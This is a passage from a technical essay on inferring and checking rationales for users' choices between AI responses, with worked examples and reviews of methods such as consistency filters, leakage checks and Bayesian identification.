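Letting users correct the inferences can help when a dimension gets undeserved credit for a choice. After each choice, Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants the three dimensions on which the options differed most, phrased as inferences such as "You aren't into action intensity". One group could affirm or remove each inference, and another could move it along a five-level scale. A removed inference counts as zero in the average that produces $\bar\theta$. If Ines removed "You like conciseness" after the kettle choice, the estimate for brevity would move towards zero.

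Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, with 20 choices each. Compared with the same number of random directions, the named dimensions raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Corrections had mixed effects on top of that:

| Type of correction | Added accuracy, dilemmas | Added accuracy, films |
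|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | 4.5 points | −0.7 points (no reliable effect) |
| Five-level scale | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

People who affirmed or removed inferences about films preferred the corrected summaries of their tastes, although these predicted their choices no better than the original summaries did. A builder who asks users to confirm a rationale should therefore also check whether it predicts their choices.

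The gain in accuracy may not come from naming the dimensions. Principal components analysis finds the directions of greatest variation without naming them. It predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions did, and dilemma choices somewhat less well. The clearer benefit of names is that people can read and correct them.

There is much less evidence for choices between AI responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues built 15 dimensions from a set of 50 responses but did not test them on people's choices. These dimensions also overlapped more than those in the other domains, with an average independence of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 to 0.90.

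### Free text or a fixed list

Free text can capture a reason that nobody anticipated, but reasons written this way are hard to count. One rationale might mention "brevity" and another "getting to the point", and a program would count these as different reasons.

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a fixed list of five dimensions: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Each dimension has five options. Those for style are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. GPT-4o receives the prompt, both responses and the label, and infers which features probably led to the choice. In the formal definition, it picks exactly one option in every dimension.

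This suits their purpose of keeping the mix of preferences stable while a model trains repeatedly on its own responses. That requires counts over thousands of pairs, and errors in individual pairs may matter less. But the method explains a single choice poorly. The kettle pair would get a feature for harmlessness and another for background knowledge, even if neither had influenced Ines. It might also get "conciseness" under style and something close to "friendly" under tone, with nothing to show which mattered.

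Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, derive their list of preferences from free text. They took 18,319 single-turn English conversations from Chatbot Arena, left out ties, and asked GPT-4o for preferences that could explain each choice. It gave a general preference, such as "conciseness", and more detailed ones, such as "single-line lambda function" for a programming question. GPT-4o grouped the resulting 4,469 distinct preferences into 230 categories, and Vodrahalli and colleagues kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. These cover more than 89% of the original preferences.

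They prompt the model to phrase every preference as wanting more of something, which removes the ambiguity of a bare word like "length". But this also prevents the model from stating a dislike directly. If Ines had simply disliked numbered lists, the model would have to guess which alternative she wanted more of, perhaps simplicity or conversation.

Some categories are also too broad to distinguish users. Clarity, which combines 474 of the original preferences, appears in 48% of the data, and thoroughness appears in 39%. The rationale "the user wants clarity" could accompany almost any choice, including Ines's choice of the kettle answer and the opposite choice.

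To check the reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of responses along with someone else's choice, and let them select several explanations from a list. The participants selected the generated explanation more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" about 8% of the time. Language models doing the same task selected the generated explanation over 90% of the time. Because the participants also knew the choice, and the people who made the choices did not take part, the result shows only that the reasons seemed plausible to observers.

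Any list also depends on the prompt and data used to produce it. The 15 dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues derived for AI responses include sustainability, community focus and historical context, but none covers accuracy or sources. They prompted the model to avoid general judgements of quality, which may explain why accuracy is missing. In the categories from Chatbot Arena, accuracy accounts for 29% of choices. No procedure could identify Ines's strongest preference using the 15 dimensions, however many choices she made.

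A builder who needs a list of reason categories can write free-text reasons for a sample of pairs, derive the list from those, and then classify the remaining pairs with an "other" option. If "other" becomes common, the builder should review the list. Keeping the free text beside the category lets the builder revise the list later without regenerating all the reasons.

### Letting the model abstain

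Some choices don't reveal a reason. Ines might have picked the chatty kettle answer because it appeared first or because she was in a hurry. If the prompt requires a reason, the model will write one, and if the format begins "The user is...", that reason will describe a lasting trait.

A consistency filter can pass lucky guesses, and letting the model abstain reduces their number. Suppose the label is hidden and the model has a real clue to 40% of the choices. It predicts 90% of those correctly and guesses at random on the rest. If it must always answer, 66% of the pairs pass, and 45% of those are lucky guesses. If it abstains on half of the pairs where it would be guessing, 51% pass and the share of lucky guesses falls to 29%. If it abstains on all of them, only 36% pass, but none are lucky guesses.

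No model detects its own guesses perfectly, so the last case is an ideal. A builder can test a prompt by including pairs of nearly identical responses, where the model should abstain. The log should record abstentions separately, since a high rate may mean the responses are too similar or the model can't infer this user's preferences.

The model may also need to abstain on only part of an answer, because a choice can reveal what someone wanted on one occasion without revealing anything lasting about them. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) build a method meant to separate a user's stable traits from whatever is specific to one situation, which they call an episode.

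Their method doesn't write a readable reason for each past choice. A language model takes both responses and the label, so it knows what the user chose, and produces a vector $r$ that represents an estimated persona. The method then projects such vectors into a shared space and replaces each result $w$ with the nearest of $P$ patterns, $z^{(1)}$ to $z^{(P)}$, learned from all users:

$$m^* = \underset{m \in \{1,\dots,P\}}{\arg\min}\ \lVert w - z^{(m)} \rVert$$

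These selected patterns make up the user's persona. Details specific to one choice should drop out, because the same pattern must apply to many people. One version of the method uses the persona and the current request to describe what the user probably wants now, with separate fields for attributes such as persona, value, intent and style. Zhang and colleagues report better predictions than their baselines, including SynthesizeMe, with notable gains in difficult tests where the episode changed.

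The formula always selects the nearest pattern, even if it fits poorly, so a choice that Ines made in a hurry would still contribute to her persona. A natural addition would be a distance limit beyond which a choice contributes nothing.

The distinction is just as useful when prompting a model to write readable reasons. The prompt can include one field for what this request called for and another for what the user tends to prefer, and allow either to be empty. For the kettle question, the model could write "a simple household job that needs few steps" in the first field and leave the second empty until other choices suggest a pattern. The persona writer would receive only the second field, so a preference for short kettle instructions would not be treated as a general preference for short answers.

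### Splitting the work into stages

Even without the label, a model may take a liking to one response and then write criteria that defend it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, try to prevent this by dividing the work among separate prompts. They used the procedure to make training data for a generative reward model, drawing on a pool of about 109,000 preference pairs, with a large Qwen model as the writer:

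1. **List the differences.** The model reads the request and both responses, and lists up to six differences, including points in favour of each response. For each difference it quotes up to 20 words from either side. It marks the difference as material or immaterial and must not name a winner.
2. **Write the criteria.** The next prompt contains the request and the list of differences, but not the responses. The model turns material differences into two to five pass-or-fail rules. Each rule must refer to a listed difference and quote the words in the request that justify it, and it must not reveal which response is better.
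3. **Apply the criteria.** With the responses back in the prompt, the model compares them on one rule at a time and may declare a tie. It can't change the rules.
4. **Judge.** The model weighs the results and picks a winner in at most 60 words.
5. **Check.** The procedure discards the example if the winner differs from the label, or if any quotation doesn't appear word for word in the response.

Withholding the responses in the second step makes it harder to invent a rule around a striking feature that isn't on the list. The separation is partial because the list contains quotations from both responses and describes what each does better. If the first step produces a slanted list, the criteria will be slanted too.

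The quotation check is useful with any of the other prompts, especially label-shown ones. If a model claims that Ines chose the kettle answer for its safety warning, but the answer contains no such warning, the model will have nothing to quote. The check can't detect a reason that cites a real feature unrelated to the choice. For example, "The user wants to save time" could come with an accurate quotation about leaving the vinegar for an hour.

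The definition of "material" determines which reasons can be kept. A difference is material if it makes the answer more or less useful, for instance by changing a conclusion or leaving out required content. Style, wording, length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the user asks for them or the content is otherwise identical. The prompt requires the model to list any difference in length or format and mark it immaterial.

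For the kettle question, the model would probably list three differences. The material one is that the numbered answer explains how to get rid of the vinegar taste. The numbered answer's length and the other answer's friendly tone are both immaterial. The criteria would then include a rule about removing the vinegar completely, so the numbered answer would win. The final check would discard the example because Ines chose the other answer, even though her real reason was on the list as an immaterial difference.

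That rule is reasonable for Chen and colleagues, who want a general judge that doesn't reward an answer for being long. Applied to data about individual users, it would remove many of the preferences the builder wants to find. A better version here would keep the two-sided list and the quotations but mark a difference as material if it could plausibly matter to some users. The builder would then have to handle differences in length and format separately, since they are often present whether or not the user cares about them.

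### What speaks for and against each option

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Label hidden | A wrong prediction exposes a reason that doesn't fit | Half of all guesses pass; unusual choices tend to fail |
| Label shown | Nearly every pair gets a reason | The model can argue for either response, so a pass means little |
| Label hidden, then shown after a failure | Recovers pairs while keeping the stronger evidence identifiable | Mixes two standards of evidence unless the builder records them |
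| Reason for the chosen response only | Cheap and simple | No rival explanation to compare |
| Reasons for both responses | Shows whether the choice was a matter of taste | More calls; both reasons may be plausible and neither true |
| Weights estimated over several choices | Uses evidence from pairs that conflict; the user can correct it | Can't separate qualities that occur together; untested on people's choices between AI responses |
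| Free text | Can record an unexpected reason | Hard to count; similar reasons have different names |
| Fixed list | Easy to count and compare across users | Misses anything not on the list; broad categories fit almost every choice |
| A reason required every time | No gaps in the data | Produces reasons for arbitrary choices, some of which pass by luck |
| Abstention allowed | Fewer lucky guesses and invented traits | Fewer examples; the model may abstain on the wrong pairs |
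| Separate stages with quotations | Catches invented evidence and makes each step open to inspection | Four model calls per pair; the definition of "material" can exclude the user's real reason |

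## Checking a reason against the choice

Ines may have picked the chatty answer about the kettle because she wanted quick instructions, liked its friendly tone, or was in a hurry. A builder can test these reasons in different ways, and a wrong reason can pass some tests much more easily than others.

### Comparing the model's own prediction with the label

The weakest test has a model write a rationale and a verdict in one output, and keeps the rationale if the verdict matches the label. SynthesizeMe uses this test. The test doesn't check whether the verdict follows from the rationale. If the model writes that Ines wants clear steps but then picks the chatty answer, the example still passes as long as Ines chose the chatty answer too.

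In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this test to build training data for a reward model that judges how well a text matches someone's writing style. Their preference pairs are synthetic. The "preferred" text is either by the same author as a writing sample or is the sample itself with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The other text comes from a different author or a language model. Qwen2.5-72B compares both texts with the sample, writes its reasoning and scores each text. They discard the reasoning if it contradicts the intended preference.

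This left about 17,200 training examples. On news articles by unfamiliar authors, a seven-billion-parameter model improved from 77.6% to 86.1% after fine-tuning on them, and to 93.8% after reinforcement learning. These results compare stages of training, so they don't show what the filter contributed. The labels also record who wrote a text, not what anyone liked. Reasoning that credits the wrong feature of an author's style still passes the filter whenever the author's own text gets the higher score.

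Tsai, Kraft and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLM Reasoning Enhances Personalized Recommender Systems*, compared filtered with unfiltered data. They had PaLM 2-M, a Google model, predict how many stars out of five an Amazon customer would give a product, and explain why. They sampled eight explanations for each training example, then trained a smaller model on the explanations and the true ratings. For beauty products, the smaller model distinguished ratings above three from the rest with 68% accuracy when trained on every explanation. Training it only on explanations whose predicted rating exactly matched the customer's reduced accuracy to 54%.

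For films and television, the same filter lowered accuracy from 63% to 59%. A looser filter, which allowed an error of one star, lowered it only to 62% and did slightly better than no filter at predicting the exact rating (36% against 35%). Tsai and colleagues suspect that filtering removed too much data. This is plausible, since PaLM 2-M predicted the exact rating for only 37% of the beauty products in the test set.

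### Asking again without the label

A stronger test checks the rationale in a separate query from the one that generated it. In this query, a model is given the prompt, both responses and the rationale, but not the label, and the rationale passes if the model picks the response the user chose. This test can also be used on rationales that were generated with the label shown.

Tsai and colleagues built an early version, called Rec-SAVER, to produce reference explanations for grading the explanations of other models. PaLM 2-M received a customer's past purchases, a new product and the customer's actual rating, and wrote several explanations of that rating. In a second call, the same model received the purchases, the product and one explanation, and predicted the rating. Tsai and colleagues kept the explanation if the prediction was exactly right.

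To check the references, the researchers asked people to rate the coherence of 100 explanations written without knowledge of the rating. The correlation between these coherence ratings and the explanations' similarity to the references was 0.36 to 0.40 for verified references and 0.28 to 0.37 for unverified ones, depending on the similarity measure. It was higher for verified references on all four measures, but with only 100 explanations, differences this small could be due to chance.

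In a fresh query, the model may be able to predict the choice without any rationale. Most people would choose the sourced answer to the ibuprofen question, so a model might pick it 90% of the time unaided, and nearly any reason attached to that pair would pass. The builder should also run the query once without the rationale and record the difference. A reason that raises the probability of the chatty kettle answer from 42% to 90% has helped the model predict the choice. A plain pass-or-fail check doesn't measure this difference, but the recommendation method in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* includes a similar comparison.

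### PARROT and its theory

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, give the fresh query a mathematical justification. Their method, Preference-Anchored Rationalization or PARROT, trains a reward model for AI-generated images in three phases:

1. **Write.** A teacher model, Qwen3-VL-32B, sees a request, two images and the human label. It compares the images on up to four aspects, such as how closely they follow the request and whether they have visible flaws. For each aspect it writes a justification, scores both images from 1 to 4 and names a winner.
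2. **Filter.** The teacher receives the rationale without the label and says which image is preferred. The pair stays only if the answer matches the label.
3. **Train.** A student model with eight billion parameters learns to write the surviving rationales and verdicts without seeing the label.

The theory treats the rationale as a latent variable, which means something that influences the data but that nobody observes. Let $x$ be the request with its two images, $z$ the label and $r$ a rationale. (Wang and colleagues write $y$ for the label and $z$ for the rationale.) The student, with parameters $\theta$, should give the recorded label a high probability. To calculate this probability exactly, one would have to add up the contributions of every rationale anybody could write:

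$$P_\theta(z \mid x) = \sum_r P_\theta(r \mid x)\,P_\theta(z \mid x, r)$$

That is impossible, so the method works with a quantity that is never larger than the logarithm of this probability and is easier to estimate. Let $q(r \mid x, z)$ be the distribution of rationales that the teacher writes when it knows the label. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the sum into an average over the teacher's rationales. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a rule known as Jensen's inequality, so

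$$\log P_\theta(z \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\big[\log P_\theta(z \mid x, r)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(r \mid x, z)\,\|\,P_\theta(r \mid x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Raising it pushes up the floor under the probability of the label.

The expectation is the prediction term, which is high when the teacher's rationales make the recorded label probable. The phase 2 filter is meant to raise this term by removing rationales that don't make the label probable.

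The other term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. It compares the rationales the teacher writes when given the label with those the student would write without it. Phase 3 reduces this divergence. The teacher's distribution is fixed by then, so training can change only $\mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}[\log P_\theta(r \mid x)]$, and maximising that is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's rationales. The equation has two terms, although Wang and colleagues describe three, one for each phase. Phase 1 supplies the distribution $q$ that appears in both.

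The bound falls short of the true value by exactly $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(r \mid x, z)\,\|\,P_\theta(r \mid x, z))$. The ideal $q$ would therefore be the student's own probabilities for each rationale after learning the label. Suppose a model considers only three reasons for the kettle choice:

| Reason | Probability before seeing the label | Probability of the chatty answer, given this reason | Probability after seeing the label |
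|---|---|---|---|
| Wants clear steps | 60% | 10% | 14% |
| Wants quick instructions | 30% | 90% | 64% |
| Likes a friendly tone | 10% | 90% | 21% |

The overall probability of the chatty answer is 0.06 + 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.42, with a logarithm of −0.87. If the teacher always writes "wants quick instructions", the bound is log 0.9 + log 0.3 = −1.31. If it always writes "likes a friendly tone", which is Ines's true reason, the bound is log 0.9 + log 0.1 = −2.41. Both reasons predict her choice equally well, so the second bound is lower only because the true reason had a lower initial probability under the model.

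The theory defines a valid rationale as one with enough information to predict the preference. The two reasons are equally valid by that definition, and the mathematics favours the more typical one. This suits Wang and colleagues' goal of predicting how people in general judge images. In a dataset about one user, however, a high bound is weak evidence that the reasons are the user's own.

### What PARROT's filter checks

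Wang and colleagues define the filter as

$$C(x, z, r) = \mathbb{1}\Big[\underset{z'}{\arg\max}\; P_{\text{teacher}}(z' \mid x, r) = z\Big]$$

and keep a pair if $C = 1$. This approximates the prediction term loosely. It uses the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's, and a rationale that makes the label 51% probable counts as much as one that makes it 99% probable.

The published prompt for the check departs further from the formula. In the formula, $x$ includes the images, but the prompt contains only the request and the full text of the rationale, with its scores, winners and summary. The teacher has to identify the preferred image from that text. If image A has the higher score on every aspect, the teacher can answer just by reading the scores. The check can therefore catch a rationale that supports the wrong image or neither image, but not one that supports the right image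 with a false detail, such as a sunset that isn't there, because the teacher doesn't see the images.

The filter kept about 72% of rationales, reducing 30,000 image-editing pairs to about 21,600 and 50,000 image-generation pairs to about 36,000. Wang and colleagues describe three common faults among the rejected rationales: some mentioned things that weren't in the images, some favoured the other image despite the hint, and some were too vague to distinguish the two images.

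More than a quarter failed, which is odd because the teacher was given the answer and the check included its verdicts. Without the hint, the same teacher agrees with people on 64% to 76% of pairs across five benchmark tests, so 72% with the hint isn't obviously higher. The comparison is rough because the pairs are different and the check also allows a tie. Still, the teacher may have followed its own judgment instead of the hint more often than the method intends.

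To show that the gains did not come simply from copying a larger model, Wang and colleagues trained the same student by direct distillation. It learned from the same quantity of the teacher's output, but without the label-guided procedure. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | MMRB2, generation | MMRB2, editing | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, generation | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
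| Student before training | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Teacher | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| Student, direct distillation | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| Student, PARROT | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |

PARROT beats direct distillation by 6.8 percentage points on the generation part of MMRB2 and by 17.3 on the editing part of GenAI-Bench. It also slightly outperforms its much larger teacher everywhere. These are good results for the whole procedure, but they don't isolate the filter's effect, because PARROT differs from the baseline both in giving the teacher human labels and in filtering what the teacher writes. Labels from tens of thousands of pairs could improve agreement with people even if the filter did nothing.

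Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a comparison that would settle this. The comparison would require three student models: one trained on all 80,000 rationales generated with the label shown, one on the 57,600 that pass the filter, and one on a random 57,600. The random set would control for the amount of data, which filtering changes along with its quality.

Any errors that pass the check also carry over into the next step. Wang and colleagues want a model that can score a single image, so they show the teacher one image at a time, with the rationale that passed as a hint. They instruct the teacher not to mention the hint and to write as if the judgement were its own. If the rationale mentions a sunset that isn't in the image, the sunset could then appear in the training data as an independent observation.

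### The arithmetic of a two-way choice

Suppose a model writes the right reason for 40% of pairs. Right reasons pass the test 95% of the time, and wrong ones pass 55% of the time because many of them still favour the chosen response. Out of 100 pairs, 38 pass with a right reason and 33 with a wrong one, so only 54% of the pairs that pass have a right reason.

| Situation | Right reasons that pass | Wrong reasons that pass | Pairs kept | Right reasons among those kept |
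|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among five options | 95% | 20% | 50% | 76% |
| Choice between two | 95% | 55% | 71% | 54% |
| Choice between two, with wrong reasons written to fit | 95% | 85% | 89% | 43% |
| The rationale gives away the answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The filter works much better with five options. When the rationale reveals the answer, everything passes and the share of right reasons stays at 40%, the same as before filtering. The pass rate rises as the filter gets worse, so a high pass rate is not a sign of quality. The two-way example keeps 71% of pairs, almost the same as PARROT, but nearly half of the reasons it keeps are wrong.

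A builder can use the pass rate to estimate the share of right reasons, but only with two further numbers. If right reasons pass at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, and the overall pass rate is $p$, then the share of right reasons before filtering is

$$s = \frac{p - b}{a - b}$$

With $p = 0.71$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.55$, this gives the original 40%. To estimate $b$, the builder can run the test on reasons that are probably wrong, such as those written for other users who asked similar questions. The builder can estimate $a$ from a small set of pairs whose users explained their choices. A small error in $b$ changes the result a lot. If $b$ is really 0.65, only 20% of the reasons were right before filtering, and only 27% of those that passed are right.

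Retries make matters worse for the hardest pairs. Suppose the model can't find the true reason for a pair at all, perhaps because Ines chose in a hurry. Every rationale it writes will be wrong, and each has a 55% chance of passing. The pair enters the dataset 55% of the time with one try, 80% with two and 96% with four, since

$$1 - 0.45^4 \approx 0.96$$

Allowing several tries per pair can lower the quality of the whole dataset. Say the model never finds the right reason for half of the pairs and finds it on 80% of tries for the other half, so that 40% of first attempts are again right. With one try per pair, 71 of every 100 pairs are kept, and 54% of those have the right reason. If the builder allows up to four tries and keeps the first reason that passes the check, 98 pairs are kept, but only 45% have the right reason. Only about six of the 27 extra pairs have the right reason.

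The builder can make better use of the same four tries by always running all four and keeping a pair only when at least three pass. This leaves 65 pairs, and a rationale drawn at random from the passing ones is right 61% of the time. These figures assume that the tries are independent. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real improvement will be smaller.

### Asking follow-up questions

A wrong reason that passes one test by luck may fail the next. With the rates above, requiring a reason to pass two independent tests would raise the share of right reasons among those kept from 54% to 67%, and requiring three would raise it to 77%. Each test has to use a different question, because repeating the same question is not an independent test.

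Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, tried this on multiple-choice questions with a method called CREST. Their model writes 16 rationales for each question and answers the question from each one. It then uses the same rationale to answer a follow-up about every option, asking whether that option is correct. If a question has $F$ options, a rationale gets a score $\tilde z$ from 0 to $F$ for its follow-ups. Lee and colleagues keep it if the original answer was right and

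$$\tilde z \ge F - t$$

where the tolerance $t$ is the number of follow-ups it may fail. With the maximum tolerance, the follow-ups have no effect, and the method reduces to keeping every rationale that ends in the right answer. This makes it easy to isolate what the extra filter adds.

The gains were consistent but small, ranging from 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points across three sets of questions and two models. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 66.1% on ReClor, a set of logic questions from graduate admissions tests. GPT-4o also rated the filtered model's reasoning as more logically robust on 100 ReClor questions (2.92 versus 2.66). But fine-tuning on the answers alone reached 77.4% on ReClor, compared with 69.5% for CREST's full procedure, which adds a stage of preference training. On the other two sets, the full procedure was slightly more accurate with Llama.

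On two of the question sets, accuracy was highest when the filter allowed two failures, and on ReClor it was highest with three. On those first two sets, allowing no failures still beat keeping every rationale, although it left only 42% and 74% of the rationales for training. A strict filter can therefore help even after removing a lot of data, unlike the exact-rating filter that Tsai and colleagues tried on beauty products.

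CREST's follow-up questions don't carry over directly to preference pairs. With two responses, whether the user chose the first determines whether they chose the second, so asking about both adds nothing. Other questions are easy to write but have no known answer. For example, nobody recorded whether Ines would have picked the numbered list if it had been friendlier.

Her other choices do have known answers, so they can be used to test a reason. "Ines prefers short answers" explains the kettle choice, but it predicts the wrong response for the landlord and the potatoes. "Ines likes a friendly tone" predicts the film choice correctly and makes no prediction about the potatoes, since neither answer was noticeably warmer. This test needs a "does not apply" option, or it will penalize every reason that is true only of some requests. It also needs to allow some wrong predictions, because people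 make exceptions. SynthesizeMe's validation pairs provide related evidence, but they score a whole set of examples, whereas this test scores each reason separately.

### Reconstructing what the user did

*Recon* makes it harder for a poor reason to pass by luck, because a model must use the reason to predict what a person said, such as a judge's next question in court or a comment on Reddit, rather than pick between two options. First, a model sees the conversation and what the person said next, and writes four candidate accounts of the person's thinking. For each account, a separate query gives a model the conversation and that account, and the model predicts what the person will say. A judge model compares each prediction with the person's actual words for style, intent and values, and the method keeps the account that led to the closest match.

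The paper illustrates the idea with someone who orders orange juice in a café. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order, but a model given that thought would more naturally predict water. Given "I like orange juice", it would predict orange juice. If the choice were between orange juice and a sandwich, both thoughts would pass the check.

To test whether the selected accounts were useful, the researchers added them to examples of a person's past behaviour and had a model predict new statements. They compared these predictions with ones based on unselected accounts. Excluding ties, predictions based on selected accounts won 54.7% of the time with Qwen3-8B and 53.5% with GPT-5-mini. The model that judged the comparisons had also selected the accounts, which could favour the method. With a judge from another company, the rate for Qwen3-8B fell to 52.1% (confidence interval 50.4%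 to 53.9%). Two human raters gave the GPT-5-mini version a win rate of 60.7%, but they saw only 100 comparisons.

The advantage is probably real but fairly small. There is some evidence that the accounts are specific to a person. For the US Supreme Court, the win rate was 61.3% when the examples and the prediction concerned the same justice, and 49.0% when the examples came from someone else. The paper acknowledges that an account can pass the check without being the person's true reasoning.

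Recon also trained a model to write its reasoning and the person's next words together, but rewarded it only for the words. When used as examples, its reasoning was worse than unselected accounts, winning only 38.4% of comparisons. A model can learn to predict what someone will do without writing reasons that help another model predict it. The weakest test may have the same problem, because it also checks only the verdict.

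In a preference pair, the user only chose between responses that an AI wrote, so asking a model to reconstruct the chosen response word for word would mostly reward rationales that describe it well. A builder could instead give a model only the request and the rationale, have it write the answer this user would want, and check whether the result is closer to the chosen response or the rejected one. "The user wants to descale a kettle" would probably produce numbered steps and fail. "The user likes a friendly tone" should produce something closer to the chatty answer the user chose. "The user wants quick instructions" would also pass, so this test too can accept two plausible reasons for the same choice.

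Recon always keeps the best of its four candidates, even if all four are poor, so anyone using it as a filter should add a minimum score. It also needs more language model calls than a fresh query, with nine for each example with four candidates.

### Finding and removing answer leakage

All the tests that use a separate query work only if the rationale doesn't give away the answer. Rationales often do give it away when the writer knows the label. Tsai and colleagues found that many explanations contained phrases like "the user gave a rating of 5 because", which let the checking model copy the rating.

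Leakage takes several forms, and no single check finds them all. Suppose the chatty kettle answer appears as response 2. The table shows what a checking model would probably pick with different rationales:

| Rationale | With neither response visible | With both visible | With both visible and their order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Response 2 suits this user better." | Response 2 | Chatty answer | Numbered list |
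| "The user wants to boil half vinegar and half water for an hour." | A guess | Chatty answer | Chatty answer |
| "The user wants quick instructions." | A guess | Chatty answer | Chatty answer |
| "The user likes a friendly tone." | A guess | Chatty answer | Chatty answer |

To test whether rationales give away the answer, a builder can hide both responses and have a model pick the chosen one from the rationale alone. A rationale that only describes the user's tastes doesn't indicate which response is which, so the model should be right about half the time if the order is randomised. If it is right 80% of the time, and it guesses whenever the rationale doesn't leak the answer, then 60% of the rationales contain the answer. PARROT's check is a problem for anyone who wants to copy it because it hides the images, so a rationale can pass only if its text already indicates which image is better.

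Reversing the order of the responses also catches this fault. A rationale that relies on the label "Response 2" now points to the numbered list, while one that describes the user's actual taste still points to the chatty answer. The builder must leave the rationale unchanged when reversing the responses.

Neither check detects the vinegar rationale, which copies content from the chosen answer. A program can look for copying by counting the word sequences that a rationale shares with each response and flagging the rationale if it overlaps much more with the chosen one. This will miss paraphrases. Testing the rationale on the user's other pairs helps catch them, because a description of one answer about a kettle is useless for choosing a film.

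Leaks are harder to remove than to find. Tsai and colleagues deleted every sentence that contained "a rating of", "stars" or "scores" before running the check. This rule is easy to apply, but it would miss "the user loved this product". In their film data, it would also delete "the film stars her favourite actor", which may be the real reason for the user's choice. They describe the step as manual and hope to improve it.

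Recon's prompt forbids the writer to quote or allude to what the person said. When the researchers use the reconstruction score to train the writer, they add a penalty:

$$\text{reward} = \text{average match} - 2 \times \text{copying}$$

The average match is at most 1. Copying is 1 if a judge model finds the person's words, or a close paraphrase of them, in the account, and 0 if not. Any detected copying therefore makes the reward negative, however good the reconstruction is. Without a penalty like this, training would teach the writer to copy, because copying is the easiest way to get a high score. The version that only selects among candidates relies on the prompt to prevent copying.

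When a rationale has separate fields, as in PARROT, the builder can hide the scores, winners and summary during the check and show the images instead. For free text, the builder can have a model rewrite the rationale as a statement about the user that mentions neither response. The builder should then run the check again on the rewritten version and store that version in the dataset, because storing the original would put the leak back into the training data.

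The pass rate is worth recording both before and after cleaning. If 90% of rationales pass with their verdicts included and 60% pass without them, up to a third of the original passes depended on the leaked verdicts. Some of the drop may come from useful content that the cleaning removed, so a person should read a sample of the rationales that changed from pass to fail.

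## Telling content from style when the user gave no reason

A rationale can leak nothing, invent no details, and pass every other check on its pair, yet still be wrong. Suppose Ines asks a chatbot to convert a cake recipe from cups to grams. One answer gives the right weights in a neat table. The other gets the flour wrong and lists the weights in a long paragraph. Ines picks the table. She may have wanted accuracy, or she may just like formatting. Both reasons predict her choice, so a consistency filter keeps both.

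Statisticians call this an identification problem. Neither more data of the same kind nor a stricter filter can distinguish between two explanations that predict the same data. Chen and colleagues avoid the question by treating most formatting as unimportant in their prompt, but a builder who wants to know one user's tastes needs a case where the explanations predict different choices.

### What one more choice is worth

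Bayes' rule gives the odds between two reasons after a series of choices $z_1$ to $z_n$. If $A$ is "wants accuracy" and $F$ is "likes formatting", and each choice depends only on the user's reason, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid z_1,\dots,z_n)}{P(F \mid z_1,\dots,z_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(F)} \times \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(z_t \mid A)}{P(z_t \mid F)}$$

Each fraction in the product is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a choice is under one reason than under the other. Suppose a user picks the response favoured by their reason 90% of the time, whichever reason they have. On the recipe pair, both reasons favour the table, so the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1 and the odds don't change. If the right weights had been in the paragraph and the wrong ones in the table, choosing the paragraph would have given a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Two such choices would multiply the odds by 9 × 9 = 81.

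| Choices | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "wants accuracy", starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of pairs where the reasons agree | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| One pair where they disagree, accurate answer chosen | 9 | 90% | 69% |
| Two pairs where they disagree, accurate answer chosen both times | 81 | 99% | 95% |
| Three pairs where they disagree, accurate answer chosen twice | 9 | 90% | 69% |

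The builder can learn which reason is right only from conflicting pairs, where the two reasons predict different choices. Two such pairs are nearly enough, while a hundred pairs like the recipe would not help. The builder needs more conflicting pairs when users choose less consistently. If each reason predicts its choice only 70% of the time, one conflicting pair gives a ratio of 2.3, and it takes six to exceed 81.

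Many users won't, by chance, supply enough pairs on which the two reasons disagree. If the reasons disagree on one pair in five, a user with ten pairs has an 11% chance of supplying no such pairs and a 38% chance of supplying at most one.

A user who wants accuracy can only act on errors she notices. Suppose Ines wants accuracy but would spot the wrong flour weight only half the time, and picks at random when she doesn't. She would then choose the accurate paragraph 70% of the time. If she chose the inaccurate table, the odds in favour of "likes formatting" would be 3 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 if she always spotted the error. Choosing the well-formatted wrong answer is therefore fairly weak evidence that a user doesn't care about accuracy.

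She may also care about both. The next table adds a user who weighs them equally, and shows how often each user would pick the response named in the second column:

| Pair | Response | Wants accuracy | Likes formatting | Wants both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and formatted, or wrong and plain | The right one | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Right and plain, or wrong and formatted | The right one | 90% | 10% | 50% |
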